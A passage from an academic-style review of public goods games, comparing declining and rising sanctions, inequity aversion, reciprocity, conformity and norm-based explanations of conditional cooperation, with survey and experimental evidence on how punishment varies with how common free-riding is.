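With a multiplier of 2.5 and a basic punishment cost of 0.4, free-riders stopped dominating once the basic fine passed about 0.46 in the first version and 0.54 in the second. The critical fine was roughly 15% lower when punishers were harsher where cooperation was common. This figure compares the two versions with each other, although the abstract describes it as a saving over uniform enforcement. Across the other fines and costs that Lee and colleagues tried, the saving was between 10% and 20%. The second version's critical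 fine fell to about 0.51 when each type began in solid blocks instead of scattered at random.

The payoffs help to explain the difference. The following table assumes a basic fine of 0.5, a basic cost of 0.4 and a group in which every contributor is a norm-responsive punisher:

| Free-riders in a group of five | Harsher where cooperation is common: fine per free-rider | Cost per punisher | Harsher where cooperation is rare: fine per free-rider | Cost per punisher |
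|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

A lone punisher facing four free-riders must pay to fine each of them. Doubling the fine raises that cost to 3.2, more than the punisher could earn from the game, while each free-rider loses only 1. Punishers who double the fine in such groups soon disappear. Those who double it only in mostly cooperative groups survive along the edges of those groups. Each neighbour they win over makes further groups mostly cooperative, so the area where fines are doubled spreads.

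The table also shows that neither version has a truly rising sanction. Even when punishers are harsher where cooperation is rare, a free-rider is fined 2 in a group with four contributors and 1 in a group with only one. Only contributors impose fines, so doubling each fine cannot fully make up for a shortage of punishers. Lee and colleagues therefore compared a steep decline in the sanction with a much flatter, more uneven one. A rising sanction might work better under an outside institution with its own budget than their second version suggests.

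### What these simulations say about people

A spatial simulation can show which punishment rule would spread among players who copy successful neighbours, and why, but not that people follow either rule, because the programmer supplies both. The result also depends on the grid, where a player always meets the same four neighbours and can benefit from a cooperative border that advances one square at a time. Many people can instead leave a bad group or deal with strangers.

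Lee and colleagues give everyday examples of harsher enforcement where compliance is high. They write that traffic police patrol safe districts more aggressively than crime-ridden ones, and that neighbourhoods ostracize a rare cheat more harshly than a habitual free-rider. Ke and colleagues' general statement about institutions implies nearly the reverse. Neither paper measures enforcement, so these descriptions motivate the models without testing them.

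In some recent models, the game changes with the state of the group but punishment does not. In Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, the multiplier on contributions rises with the share of contributors. Lee and colleagues cite this paper as an example of adjusting punishment intensity, but the feedback changes the return from contributing. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) extends the approach to other relationships between that return and the share of contributors, and also covers games with peer punishment.

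If the return on contributions rises as more people contribute, contributing can become more attractive even if the penalty for free-riding is fixed. In a group of five, contributing a token has a net cost of 0.6 if the multiplier is 2, but only 0.2 if it is 4. For someone equally sensitive to the norm in both cases, a fixed penalty of 0.4 would outweigh the second cost but not the first. The falling net cost then has the effect that Traxler and Spichtig attribute to the penalty.

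### Whether threatened groups punish more

Widespread free-riding can endanger a group, so evidence that endangered groups punish more would indirectly support the view that sanctions rise as free-riding spreads. *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2016) describes simulations in which threats such as drought or invasion lower everyone's basic payoff. Higher threat led to more cooperation and more players who punished free-riders.

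This result relies on an assumption of diminishing returns. A player with payoff p has a fitness of 1 − e^(−0.1p), and fitness determines how readily a strategy spreads. When everyone's payoff falls from 30 to 10, a small difference in payoff matters about seven times as much. Threat therefore strengthens selection in general, and punishers benefit because they induce their neighbours to cooperate. The threat is external and does not depend on how many people free-ride.

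In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) tested a different kind of threat, competition with another group. They analysed the decisions of 122 Dutch students in groups of six, some of which competed with another group for a bonus. Participants in competing groups spent an average of €0.39 on punishing free-riders, compared with €0.17 in the other groups. The statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak once the analysis allowed for differences between groups. Competition also had no clear effect of its own once the analysis accounted for how much more strongly people in competing groups responded to the punishment they expected from others. That stronger response looks like conformist punishment, which can rise or fall as free-riding spreads.

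The early months of COVID-19 provided a much larger test. Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared survey answers from 30,431 people in 43 countries, collected in 2019 and between March and July 2020. They had predicted that norms would become stricter and that people would punish violations more often. Instead, the average frequency of punishment fell from 3.00 to 2.96 on a five-point scale, and a measure of how strict norms were in general also fell slightly, though both changes were too small to matter much.

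Norms about hand washing did become stronger in almost every country. A threat may therefore strengthen the norms that help people deal with it without making people harsher towards norm violations in general. Andrighetto and colleagues also suggest that culture may change too slowly for the effect to appear within a few months. Either way, their survey does not support the idea that a threatened society quickly punishes more.

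### Formal and informal sanctions

The two views conflict if they describe the same sanction, but they could both be right if guilt and disapproval weaken as free-riding spreads while courts and agencies become stricter. The riot evidence is consistent with this second possibility, since judges increased a formal penalty and the data do not cover what rioters' neighbours thought of them.

The division is only approximate. Formal sanctions also decline once enforcers are overstretched, and a minority of experimental subjects punish free-riders more when cooperation is rare. A formal response may come late. Courts raised sentences only after the riots had spread to several cities, and a society near its tipping point might pass it before formal sanctions rise.

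Both kinds of sanction can operate together. Suppose the informal penalty in the running example is still 4(1 − n), and an institution adds a fine of f × n, which costs everyone the same however sensitive they are to the norm. With a cost of 1, a person contributes if

4θ(1 − n) + fn > 1

If f is 0.5, the cooperative state still has about 7% free-riders, but the tipping point moves from 83% to 92%. A person of average sensitivity contributes until 86% of others free-ride, instead of 75%. People are still conditional cooperators, and universal free-riding is still stable, because even the largest fine is less than the cost of contributing.

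If f is 1.2, the fine exceeds the cost when everyone free-rides, so universal free-riding cannot last. The tipping point disappears, and so does conditional cooperation, because people now become more willing to contribute as free-riding spreads. Therefore, only a rising formal sanction that is too weak to replace the informal one is compatible with the conditional cooperation that experimenters observe.

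## The view that conditional cooperation needs no sanction

People might match what others contribute even if nobody disapproved of free-riding and no free-rider felt guilty. They may dislike earning more or less than others, want to return kindness, or copy whatever is common. Contributing may also pay better when others contribute.

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, uses a prisoner's dilemma to show that unconditional altruism is not enough to explain conditional cooperation. Two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator 0. Cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 2 so that the partner gets 4 more. Cooperating with a defector means giving up only 1 so that the partner gets 5 more. So an altruist who would make the first sacrifice would also make the second. A conditional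 cooperator must care more about the partner's earnings when the partner cooperates.

### Dislike of unequal earnings

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people will give up money to bring their earnings closer to those of others. They call this inequity aversion. In a group of N people, a person i who earns xᵢ has the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

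The sums run over all the other players j. α measures how much the person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that β is below 1. Someone with β = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar.

In the linear public goods game everyone receives the same amount from the project, so differences in earnings come only from differences in contributions. Each token in the project pays m to every player, so giving one more token lowers a person's own earnings by 1 − m. It also narrows the earnings gap with players who gave more and widens the gap with those who gave the same or less.

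Suppose three of the four players in the Zurich game, where m is 0.4, each give 10 tokens. Each of the fourth player's first 10 tokens costs 0.6 and reduces the discomfort of being ahead by β. A fourth player with β above 0.6 therefore gives 10, and one with a lower β gives nothing. Nobody gives more than 10, since an eleventh token would cost money and put the giver behind.

Now suppose that k of the other players free-ride and the rest all give the same amount. Matching the contributors is worthwhile if

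β × (N − 1 − k)/(N − 1) − α × k/(N − 1) ≥ 1 − m

Rearranging gives

k/(N − 1) ≤ (m + β − 1)/(α + β)

The right-hand side is a cut-off share of free-riders, like the one in Traxler and Spichtig's model. If m is 0.75 and α and β are both 0.8, the cut-off is 34%. In a group of eleven, a person with these values contributes if at most three of the ten others free-ride. If α were 2, the person would tolerate only one free-rider, because being exploited would upset them more.

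Fehr and Schmidt prove that the cut-off is always below m/2. In the Zurich game, m/2 is 20%, and a single free-rider is a third of the other players, so one known free-rider should stop everyone from contributing. An inequity-averse person in that game would match the lowest of the other three contributions, giving at most 4 tokens if the others gave 4, 6 and 8. The Zurich subjects saw only averages, so anyone who suspected that the individual contributions were uneven had a reason to give less than the average. This might explain part of what Fischbacher and colleagues called a self-serving bias.

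Fehr and Schmidt estimated α and β from ultimatum games to see how much cooperation the theory predicts. In these games, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. They put 40% of people at β = 0.6 and gave the rest a β too low for them to contribute when m is 0.5. Only 2.6% of random groups of four would consist entirely of people with β = 0.6, so nearly every group should end up free-riding. In the experiments they collected, 73% of the 1,042 subjects gave nothing in the final round.

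The theory explains individual contribution tables less well. Forty percent is well below the roughly 60 percent of people whom Thöni and Volk classify as conditional cooperators. The formula also implies that when the others all give the same amount, a person either matches it exactly or gives nothing, whereas most conditional cooperators in Zurich gave somewhat less than the average.

This view also has trouble explaining cooperation in large populations. Fehr and Schmidt mention voting and honest tax payment as cooperation that self-interest cannot explain, but a taxpayer who gets back a millionth of each dollar paid would need a β of at least 0.999999 to contribute. In Traxler and Spichtig's model of a large society, inequity aversion of this form would not lead anyone to contribute.

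### Answering kindness with kindness

In Rabin's theory, people respond to what others intended as well as to what they themselves earn. A player's kindness depends on what they gave the other player compared with what they could have given:

kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

The equitable payoff is halfway between the most and the least that the player could have given without waste, meaning without leaving one of them worse off for nobody's benefit. A player's utility is then

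own payoff + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

Suppose every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma above is multiplied by X. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives the partner 4X and could have given 0. The equitable payoff is 2X, so the kindness is one half. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 4X + 0.75 to the player and defecting is worth 6X + 0.25, so the player cooperates if X is below one quarter. If the partner defects, the partner's kindness is minus one half, and the player has both a monetary reason to defect and resentment as a reason to do so.

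Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are thus both equilibria at low stakes. Cooperation disappears when the stakes are high, because the psychological part of the utility does not grow with X. This agrees with Baader and colleagues' finding that people return cooperation more readily when defecting would gain them little.

In Rabin's theory, a player defects if a rule forces the partner to cooperate, because forced cooperation shows no kindness. Inequity aversion predicts the same response to forced and voluntary contributions, because the earnings are the same.

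Rabin's model covers only two players and ignores the order of moves. If one player moves first, the model allows an equilibrium in which the second would cooperate even after a defection. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, remove both limits by allowing any number of players, who reassess one another's kindness after each move. In their sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player always defects after a defection. After cooperation, the second player cooperates if their sensitivity to reciprocity, Y, is above 1 and defects if it is below 0.5.

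Between those values, the second player cooperates only some of the time, for example two times in three when Y is 0.75. This is because a first player who cooperates while expecting to be exploited is kinder than one who expects to be repaid. If second players always repaid cooperation, cooperating would not be kind enough to deserve repayment, but if they never repaid it, it would be kind enough.

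Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula can be applied to a public goods game in which everyone simultaneously contributes one unit or nothing. A contributor gives every other player m, a free-rider gives them nothing, and the equitable amount is m/2. If a share n of the other players free-ride, a person contributes when

Y × (N − 1) × (m²/2) × (1 − 2n) > 1 − m

Each free-rider's unkindness cancels one contributor's kindness, so nobody contributes to return kindness once half of the others free-ride. The threshold is one half because Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger place the equitable payoff at the midpoint, a choice for which they "see no deep justification". A lower equitable payoff would make people more tolerant of free-riders.

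Reciprocity also weakens in large populations. If the multiplier on contributions stays the same while the group grows, m shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the left-hand side approaches zero. One person's contribution then gives each of the others too little to count as a kindness.

*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) combines the two approaches by making kindness depend on the fairness of both the outcome and the intention. This allows for a weaker response to a forced contribution. Blount's ultimatum game experiment, which Fehr and Schmidt discuss, suggests that outcomes and intentions both matter. Some people rejected positive but unequal offers even when a random device made them, but people demanded more when a person chose the offer. Fehr and Schmidt reply that α and β can also represent reactions to intentions. That is reasonable, but the parameters must then change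 when chance replaces a person, which makes the theory harder to test.

### Copying what others do

*A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) models people who care about status as well as consumption. Their status depends on the predispositions that others infer from their actions. Many people with different tastes follow one rigid standard of behaviour if status matters enough to them, but nobody conforms if it matters little.

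Bernheim's theory only partly rivals the sanction theories, because in it a person who deviates loses esteem, which is a sanction in Traxler and Spichtig's sense. The main difference is that the standard people conform to need not be moral. The model also produces fads, which people follow without believing that they ought to.

People can copy others without caring about esteem. A villager who is unsure whether a new well will work may take the neighbours' contributions as a sign that it is worth contributing to. This cannot be the whole explanation in Zurich, where the subjects knew the payoffs and had passed a test on them. They may still have taken other people's contributions as a hint about what was sensible in an unfamiliar situation. Matching for this reason should fade as people gain experience.

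### Returns that grow with the number of contributors

In all these theories people give up money when they contribute. They need not do so if the multiplier rises steeply enough with the number of contributors. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, published in July 2026, r(j) is the multiplier when j people contribute. With N players who each contribute c or nothing, everyone receives r(j) × j × c/N, and contributors also pay c. Someone who would join j existing contributors therefore gains by doing so if

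r(j + 1) × (j + 1) − r(j) × j > N

Suppose the multiplier in a group of five rises evenly from 3 with one contributor to 6 with five:

| Other contributors | Multiplier if the person joins them | What the person gets back per unit contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.8 |

A completely selfish person with no sense of fairness and no fear of a penalty would contribute if at least two others did, and would free-ride otherwise.

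The paper's main theorem concerns which behaviour spreads when players tend to copy those with higher payoffs. If selection is weak and new behaviours appear rarely, this depends only on the multiplier under full contribution. In a population of 100 that plays in groups of five, evolution favours contributors if this multiplier is above 5.21. If the multiplier rose from 3 to only 5, contributing would still raise the payoff of someone with at least three contributors in the group, but evolution would not favour it.

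Returns that grow as others contribute cannot explain conditional cooperation in the standard laboratory game, where each token returns the same amount however much others give. They are a plausible explanation outside the laboratory. For example, half an irrigation canal may be nearly useless, so farmers who dig only when their neighbours dig may do so because digging alone would bring them little water.

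### Conditional cooperation as the content of a norm

Fehr and Schurtenberger argue that people match others because the norm itself tells them to. They describe someone who contributes g, when the norm requires g*, with the utility

- own payoff − γ × (g* − g)² if g is below g*
- own payoff if g is at least g*

The parameter γ is how strongly the person wants to comply. Under a norm of conditional cooperation, g* is the others' average contribution.

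In the Zurich game, a person weighs the 0.6 tokens lost on each token given against the discomfort, weighted by γ, of giving less than the average. The best choice is to give 0.3/γ tokens less than the average, or nothing if that would be negative. Someone with γ = 0.15 gives two tokens less than the average whenever the average is above two, while someone with γ = 0.015 or less never gives anything. The same formula produces both free-riders and people who give slightly less than others, which Traxler and Spichtig's yes-or-no model cannot do.

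A complete free-rider bears a psychological penalty of γ × g*². This is 400γ if the others give all 20 tokens, 100γ if they give 10, and zero if they give nothing. It is therefore a sanction that declines as the others give less. It declines because the norm requires less, while the desire to comply stays constant, so a person who free-rides among free-riders breaks no rule. In Traxler and Spichtig's model, that person still breaks a rule, because the norm always requires people to contribute and only the penalty for breaking it weakens.

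One way to distinguish the two is to ask people what is appropriate. In a study that Fehr and Schurtenberger review, subjects rated how appropriate different contributions were and earned money if their rating matched the most common one. They rated full contribution as the most appropriate choice whatever the others gave, but considered smaller contributions much more acceptable when the others gave little. This only partly fits a relaxed standard, since full contribution remained the ideal.

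Fehr and Schurtenberger treat norms and social preferences, such as inequity aversion and reciprocity, as compatible explanations. A group's norm defines what counts as fair or kind, and an individual's social preferences give that person a reason to comply with it. If a hierarchical group regards an unequal division as fair, for example, a member who cares about fairness would try to bring about that division instead of an equal one.

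Fehr and Schurtenberger also point out a weakness in explanations that rely only on norms. Any behaviour can be explained by supposing that a norm requires it, so researchers need to measure the norm separately. A norm about contributing also doesn't explain why people pay to punish free-riders, and Fehr and Schurtenberger find little evidence that a second norm requires them to. A dislike of inequality or a desire to retaliate can explain this punishment.

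Social preferences may therefore supply the enforcement that Traxler and Spichtig assume. Suppose that players in a group of four can fine one another after seeing all contributions, and that each token of fine costs the punisher 0.2 tokens. If three players give 20 tokens and one gives nothing, a sufficiently inequity-averse contributor will fine the free-rider 25 tokens at a cost of 5, which leaves the two with equal earnings and makes free-riding unprofitable. With m at 0.4, Fehr and Schmidt show that a single person with α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 can sustain full cooperation in this way. By their estimates, 61% of randomly formed groups would contain enough people willing to enforce cooperation.

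Inequity aversion can make a person's cooperation conditional without any sanction, but in a group that includes selfish people, it usually sustains cooperation only if people can punish free-riders.

### Why the contribution schedule cannot decide

In a group of eleven, each player contributes one unit or nothing. Each contribution returns 0.75 to every player, so contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.25. The share of the ten other players who free-ride is n. The conformity row below assumes that a player values doing what others do by z times the difference between the share who contribute and the share who do not. In the last row, each contribution instead returns 0.3 plus 0.05 times the number of contributors.

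| Explanation | A person contributes if | Example | Most free-riders the person tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining sanction, s(n) = 1 − n | θ(1 − n) > 0.25 | θ = 0.4 | 3 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | β(1 − n) − αn > 0.25 | α = β = 0.8 | 3 of 10 |
| Reciprocity | 2.8Y(1 − 2n) > 0.25 | Y = 0.3 | 3 of 10 |
| Conformity | z(1 − 2n) > 0.25 | z = 0.8 | 3 of 10 |
| Growing returns | 1.35 − n > 1 | Any selfish person | 3 of 10 |

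An experimenter who saw only this person's choices could not tell which explanation was right. When α and β are both 0.8, inequity aversion even reduces to the same formula as the conformity rule, 0.8(1 − 2n) > 0.25.

Inequity aversion is also mathematically close to a declining sanction. The term β(1 − n) is a free-rider's discomfort at being ahead of contributors, and it falls as free-riding spreads. One could call this discomfort guilt, but in Fehr and Schmidt's theory a person feels it even if nobody thinks that people ought to contribute. The term αn, a contributor's resentment at being exploited, has no counterpart in Traxler and Spichtig's model.

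The same problem arises for a whole population. People differ in θ, α, β, Y and z, and a suitable distribution of any of these can often produce the same share of willing contributors at each level of free-riding. The equilibria and tipping points depend only on those shares, so a society that slides into free-riding after crossing a tipping point may have had no sanction.

The schedule still provides some evidence for distinguishing the theories. A person who contributes when six of the ten others free-ride does not fit these forms of inequity aversion or reciprocity, but does fit the declining sanction if θ is above 0.625. Reciprocity could also fit with a different reference point, so this behaviour would be evidence against a particular formula more than against the motive.

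Social norms and stable preferences for equality or reciprocity can also explain the same behavior outside contribution schedules. People cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when the experimenter calls it the "Community Game" instead of the "Stock Market Game", but the name has no effect when one player moves first. Fehr and Schurtenberger explain that the name changes what players expect of each other, and that a second player who has already seen the first move no longer has to guess. They note that either a norm or these preferences would produce this result.

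### Where the predictions differ

Changing the situation around the contribution decision can separate the theories:

- If nobody can learn who contributed, matching that depends on disapproval or status should weaken or stop. Inequity aversion, reciprocity and learning from others should still operate, as guilt does, so matching among anonymous people is evidence only against external sanctions.
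- If computers replace the other players and no person receives their earnings, there is nobody to disappoint, repay or earn more than. Inequity aversion, reciprocity and guilt towards others then all predict that people will stop matching. People who continue may be copying, following a habit or misunderstanding the game.
- If chance or a rule determines what the others give, but real people still receive the earnings, an inequity-averse person should respond as before. A person in Rabin's theory should stop matching, because the contributions no longer show kindness. The norm theories give no clear prediction unless they specify whether a forced contribution counts as following the norm.
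- If people learn separately how many others contribute and how many approve of contributing, the first number should matter for inequity aversion and copying. A social norm should make the second matter too. The experimenter must hold beliefs about behaviour fixed, because people who hear that others approve may also expect them to contribute.

An experimenter could also test the two models against each other by holding the average contribution constant and varying how evenly the others contribute. In the Zurich game, an inequity-averse person with β above 0.6 should give 10 tokens when the others give 10 each, but nothing when they give 0, 10 and 20. Under Fehr and Schurtenberger's norm, which depends only on the average, the person should give the same amount in both cases.

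The other test is to enlarge the group until a contribution returns almost nothing to any one person. Inequity aversion and reciprocity should then no longer lead people to contribute, but guilt, disapproval and copying still could.

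## Whether people punish free-riders less where free-riding is common

If sanctions weaken as free-riding spreads, people should react more mildly to a free-rider where free-riding is common, and more harshly if sanctions strengthen. Most evidence on individual reactions supports the first prediction, but reactions usually soften much less than Traxler and Spichtig assume, and for some norms they may not soften at all.

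### A survey of eight offences in Austria

Traxler and Winter (2009), in *Survey Evidence on Conditional Norm Enforcement*, analysed interviews with 1,138 Austrians. The public broadcaster had run the survey in 2000 to study who paid the television licence fee. Interviewers described eight offences and asked how common each was, on a scale from 1 (very infrequent) to 5 (very frequent). They then asked how the respondent would react if a close acquaintance had done it. There were five possible answers:

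- be impressed
- think that the acquaintance had better not be caught
- not care
- talk to the acquaintance seriously and try to make them stop
- cool down the contact

The last two, disapproval and exclusion, are sanctions. The table shows how many of those who answered would impose either. Its last two columns give Traxler and Winter's regression results, roughly converted into percentages for an otherwise average respondent.

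| Offence | Average believed frequency | Would sanction | Would sanction if they think it very infrequent | Would sanction if they think it very frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driving | 3.6 | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Putting hazardous waste in household rubbish | 3.3 | 83% | 81% | 84% |
| Speeding | 4.2 | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| Stealing newspapers from unlocked boxes | 3.2 | 58% | 66% | 51% |
| Pretending to be sick to miss work | 3.1 | 53% | 60% | 47% |
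| Evading the television licence fee | 2.6 | 48% | 53% | 41% |
| Fare dodging | 3.0 | 46% | 51% | 41% |
| Hiring tradespeople without paying tax | 3.8 | 21% | 41% | 15% |

In the last five rows, people who thought an offence was common were less willing to sanction it. The differences for drunk driving, hazardous waste and speeding could be due to chance. Traxler and Winter call the norms against these three strong because most people would enforce them, and conclude that people enforce them however common the offence is.

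The difference between strong and weak norms is less clear than this suggests. The estimated decline for speeding is almost as large as the one for fare dodging, which is only just statistically significant. When Traxler and Winter left out the 27% of respondents with the least education, the decline for speeding became clear and there was weak evidence of one for drunk driving. Only hazardous waste still showed no sign of a decline.

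Frequency also explains little of the difference in disapproval between offences. Two thirds of respondents would sanction speeding, which they thought was the most common of the eight offences, but fewer than half would sanction licence-fee evasion, which they thought was the rarest. The sanction function therefore seems to differ between norms in both starting level and slope.

### Whether the belief causes the leniency

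The survey alone does not show that believing an offence is common makes people more lenient. Someone who evades taxes may both excuse evasion and assume that everyone does it. Someone who finds evasion appalling may assume that few people would do it. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2023) found that people reason in both directions, inferring what is right from what is common and what is common from what is right.

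Traxler and Winter tried to solve this problem with an instrument, a variable that changes people's beliefs about how common an offence is but has no other connection with how readily they sanction it. They used the local rate of licence-fee evasion, which the fee agency estimates by comparing the number of paying households with the total number of households. The rate ranged from under 5% to over 30% across the 83 districts in the survey. People in districts with more evasion thought that licence-fee evasion, improper disposal of hazardous waste, newspaper theft, false sick days and fare dodging were all more common.

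For these five offences, Traxler and Winter could estimate the effect of beliefs using only the differences in belief that local evasion predicts. Believing that newspaper theft and false sick days were more common still clearly reduced sanctions for them. The evidence was weaker for licence-fee evasion and fare dodging, and there was no effect for hazardous waste.

The instrument is valid only if districts with high evasion are not simply more tolerant. This is doubtful, because in Traxler and Spichtig's model weak sanctions cause free-riding. If people in some districts rarely disapprove of anything, evasion there will be high and sanctions low, even if beliefs about the frequency of evasion have no effect on sanctions. Traxler and Winter accept that the instrument is questionable for licence-fee evasion, but general tolerance would make it questionable for newspaper theft and false sick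 days too.

The size of the instrumental-variable estimates is another reason for caution. If people who break rules excuse themselves by saying that everyone does it, the ordinary estimates exaggerate the effect of beliefs, and the instrumental-variable estimates should be smaller. For the four offences with an effect, they were about three to four times as large. Careless answers about how common an offence is could explain this, because they make the ordinary estimates understate a real effect, but so could greater tolerance of rule-breaking in some districts. The method could not be applied to undeclared work, which has the steepest decline, because local licence-fee evasion did not predict beliefs about how common undeclared work is.

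The 2009 draft states that the pattern "reflects a causal relationship". The abstract of the journal version, *Survey evidence on conditional norm enforcement* (Traxler and Winter, 2012), mentions neither the instrument nor causation. It says that people condition their willingness to sanction on how common they believe a violation is. The survey is best treated as good evidence of a correlation, and it covers only what people say they would do.

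### An experiment with real fines

An experimenter can avoid reverse causation by controlling what people learn about others. Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2021), in *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment?*, recruited 999 Americans through an online work platform and paired them to play a prisoner's dilemma once. Two cooperators earned 18 points each and two defectors 16 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 25 and the cooperator 9. Defecting therefore earned a player 7 more points whatever the partner did.

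Participants could then punish a partner who had defected by assigning up to 10 deduction points, each of which took 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the defector. Before learning what their partner had done, 498 of the participants stated how many deduction points they would assign to a defector at each of eleven levels of cooperation in a reference group, from under 5% to over 95%. The reference group was 50 people who had played the game earlier, and its actual level of cooperation determined which answer counted.

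On average, people punished defectors slightly more when more of the reference group had cooperated. The effect was statistically clear but small, because individuals responded in very different ways:

| As cooperation became more common, the participant punished defection | Share of punishers | Share of all 498 participants |
|---|---|---|
| More | 33.7% | 22% |
| The same | 30.2% | 19% |
| Less | 19.5% | 12% |
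| In some other pattern | 16.6% | 11% |
| Never | – | 36% |

Those who punished more are norm enforcers. They assigned an average of 1.6 deduction points when fewer than 5% of the reference group had cooperated and 6.3 when more than 95% had. Their punishment took 4.8 points from the defector in the first case, less than the 7 gained by defecting, and 18.9 points in the second, far more than the gain.

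Norm enforcers were only about a fifth of participants, so they alone would raise average punishment by about 1 point between the two extremes. If everyone else's punishment had stayed constant, the average would have risen from roughly 2.2 to 3.2. The real increase was probably smaller, because some people punished less as cooperation spread. Even a small change could affect behaviour, since the overall average of 2.68 deduction points takes 8 points from a defector, barely more than the 7 gained by defecting.

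Many of the people who always punished equally seem to have cared about unequal earnings. Among those who had cooperated, the most common choice was 8 deduction points, which lowers an exploited cooperator's earnings from 9 points to 1 and the defector's from 25 to 1.

The design also helps to show why norm enforcers became lenient. Each participant had the same power to punish at every level of cooperation, and the reference group could not help punish. The leniency therefore cannot be explained by a shortage of punishers, by enforcers having too many defectors to punish, or by defectors being protected by their numbers. More likely, defection seemed less wrong when it was common, or it revealed less about the partner's character.

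The other 501 participants filled in a similar table that listed how severely the reference group had punished defectors. This information had a stronger effect. Of the 55% who punished at least once, 45.5% were conformist punishers, who punished more when the reference group had punished more, and 32.4% punished by the same amount whatever the reference group had done. Conformist punishers increased their punishment from about 0.8 deduction points to 6.5 as the reference group's punishment rose. They often copied the group's average exactly, which suggests imitation more than a change of moral opinion.

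### Whether the result holds in other experiments

A table with eleven rows may encourage people to vary their answers. The experiments in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, published in January 2024, avoided this by having people respond to one partner at a time. In the first experiment, 544 people played 25 paid rounds, each with a new computer-controlled partner. One group was told that most partners would cooperate, and 60% did, while the other was told that most would defect, and 60% did.

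Cooperators whose partner had defected punished more when most partners cooperated, but they still punished when most partners defected. This agrees with the result of Li and colleagues, and it appeared even though partners' cooperation rates differed by only 20 percentage points between the two groups.

Defectors surrounded by other defectors were much less likely to punish the rare cooperator than cooperators were to punish a rare defector. The penalty for free-riding may shrink as free-riding spreads, but there is little evidence that people start punishing contributors instead.

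In Cheung (2013), *New insights into conditional cooperation and punishment from a strategy method experiment*, 123 people at an Australian university played a public goods game in groups of three, each contributing 0, 2, 4 or 6 points. Each subject then stated how much to punish the other two players for every combination of their contributions. Punishment of one player could therefore depend on what the other contributed, and that other player was in the punisher's own group. Each unit of punishment took 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the target, and the maximum was 3 units.

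Among subjects who were willing to punish, each extra point that the third player gave raised the punishment of the target by 0.11 units. A free-rider could therefore expect about 0.7 units more punishment if the third player gave everything instead of nothing. Each point by which the target gave less than the punisher raised the punishment by 0.36 units, about three times as much as a point from the third player.

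Inequity aversion also predicts this result, so it is weaker evidence for a declining sanction than it seems. If the third player has also free-ridden, paying to punish the target leaves the punisher even further behind the third player. Someone who dislikes being behind may then hold back even if their disapproval of the target is unchanged. Li and colleagues' reference group took no part in the game, so their result is harder to explain this way.

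Nicklisch and Wolff, in *Cooperation Norms in Multiple-Stage Punishment*, found that both punishers and bystanders judged people by an absolute norm of full contribution. This counts against the idea that low contributions become acceptable once they are common, but punishment could still decline slightly, since people can keep the same standard and react less strongly to those who fall short of it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a third of the punishers did not react to the level of cooperation.

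### What happens when punishers learn about the norm

In *Nudging Enforcers*, Dimant and Gesche (2021) studied how people punish lies. In their game, one person rolled a five-sided die and reported the result, and higher reports earned more tickets in a lottery against another person. A representative sample of 1,240 Americans decided how much money to take from liars, at no cost to themselves. Before deciding, one group learned that most people in an earlier study had reported truthfully, another learned that most people in a separate study considered truthful reporting right, and a third learned neither.

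Hearing that most people were honest (descriptive information) raised punishment by 3.5 percentage points of the maximum. Hearing that most people approved of honesty (injunctive information) raised it by 2.7 points, though the evidence for this was weaker. The two effects did not differ reliably. For comparison, punishment rose by about 10 points for each extra step by which a person overstated their die roll.

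Dimant and Gesche tested only half of the prediction, since they told nobody that lying was common. The message that most people had been honest may not have surprised many participants, and the majority was slim, at 58% of 52 people.

Their follow-up study suggests that information about a norm changes judgments most where opinion is divided. They asked 1,519 other people how appropriate others would consider various lies. Without information about the norm, opinions were divided on lies that evened out an unfair disadvantage. That information made people judge these lies much more harshly, but hardly changed their view of lies that created an unfair advantage, which most already condemned. Similarly, in the Austrian survey, beliefs about frequency mattered most for the offence that respondents condemned least.

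### Moral judgement as the link

Most of these results would make sense if people treated common behaviour as less wrong. Lindstrom and colleagues found this effect on moral judgement, and also found that people judged common behaviours faster than rare ones. When they simulated a population whose members judged behaviour by how common it was, moral norms stayed stable for long periods and then changed suddenly, much as cooperation does around a tipping point.

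Newer research supports the first step of this explanation. In six studies with 2,671 people, reported in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) had participants read that a behaviour was common or uncommon. This changed both what participants thought others approved of and their own moral views.

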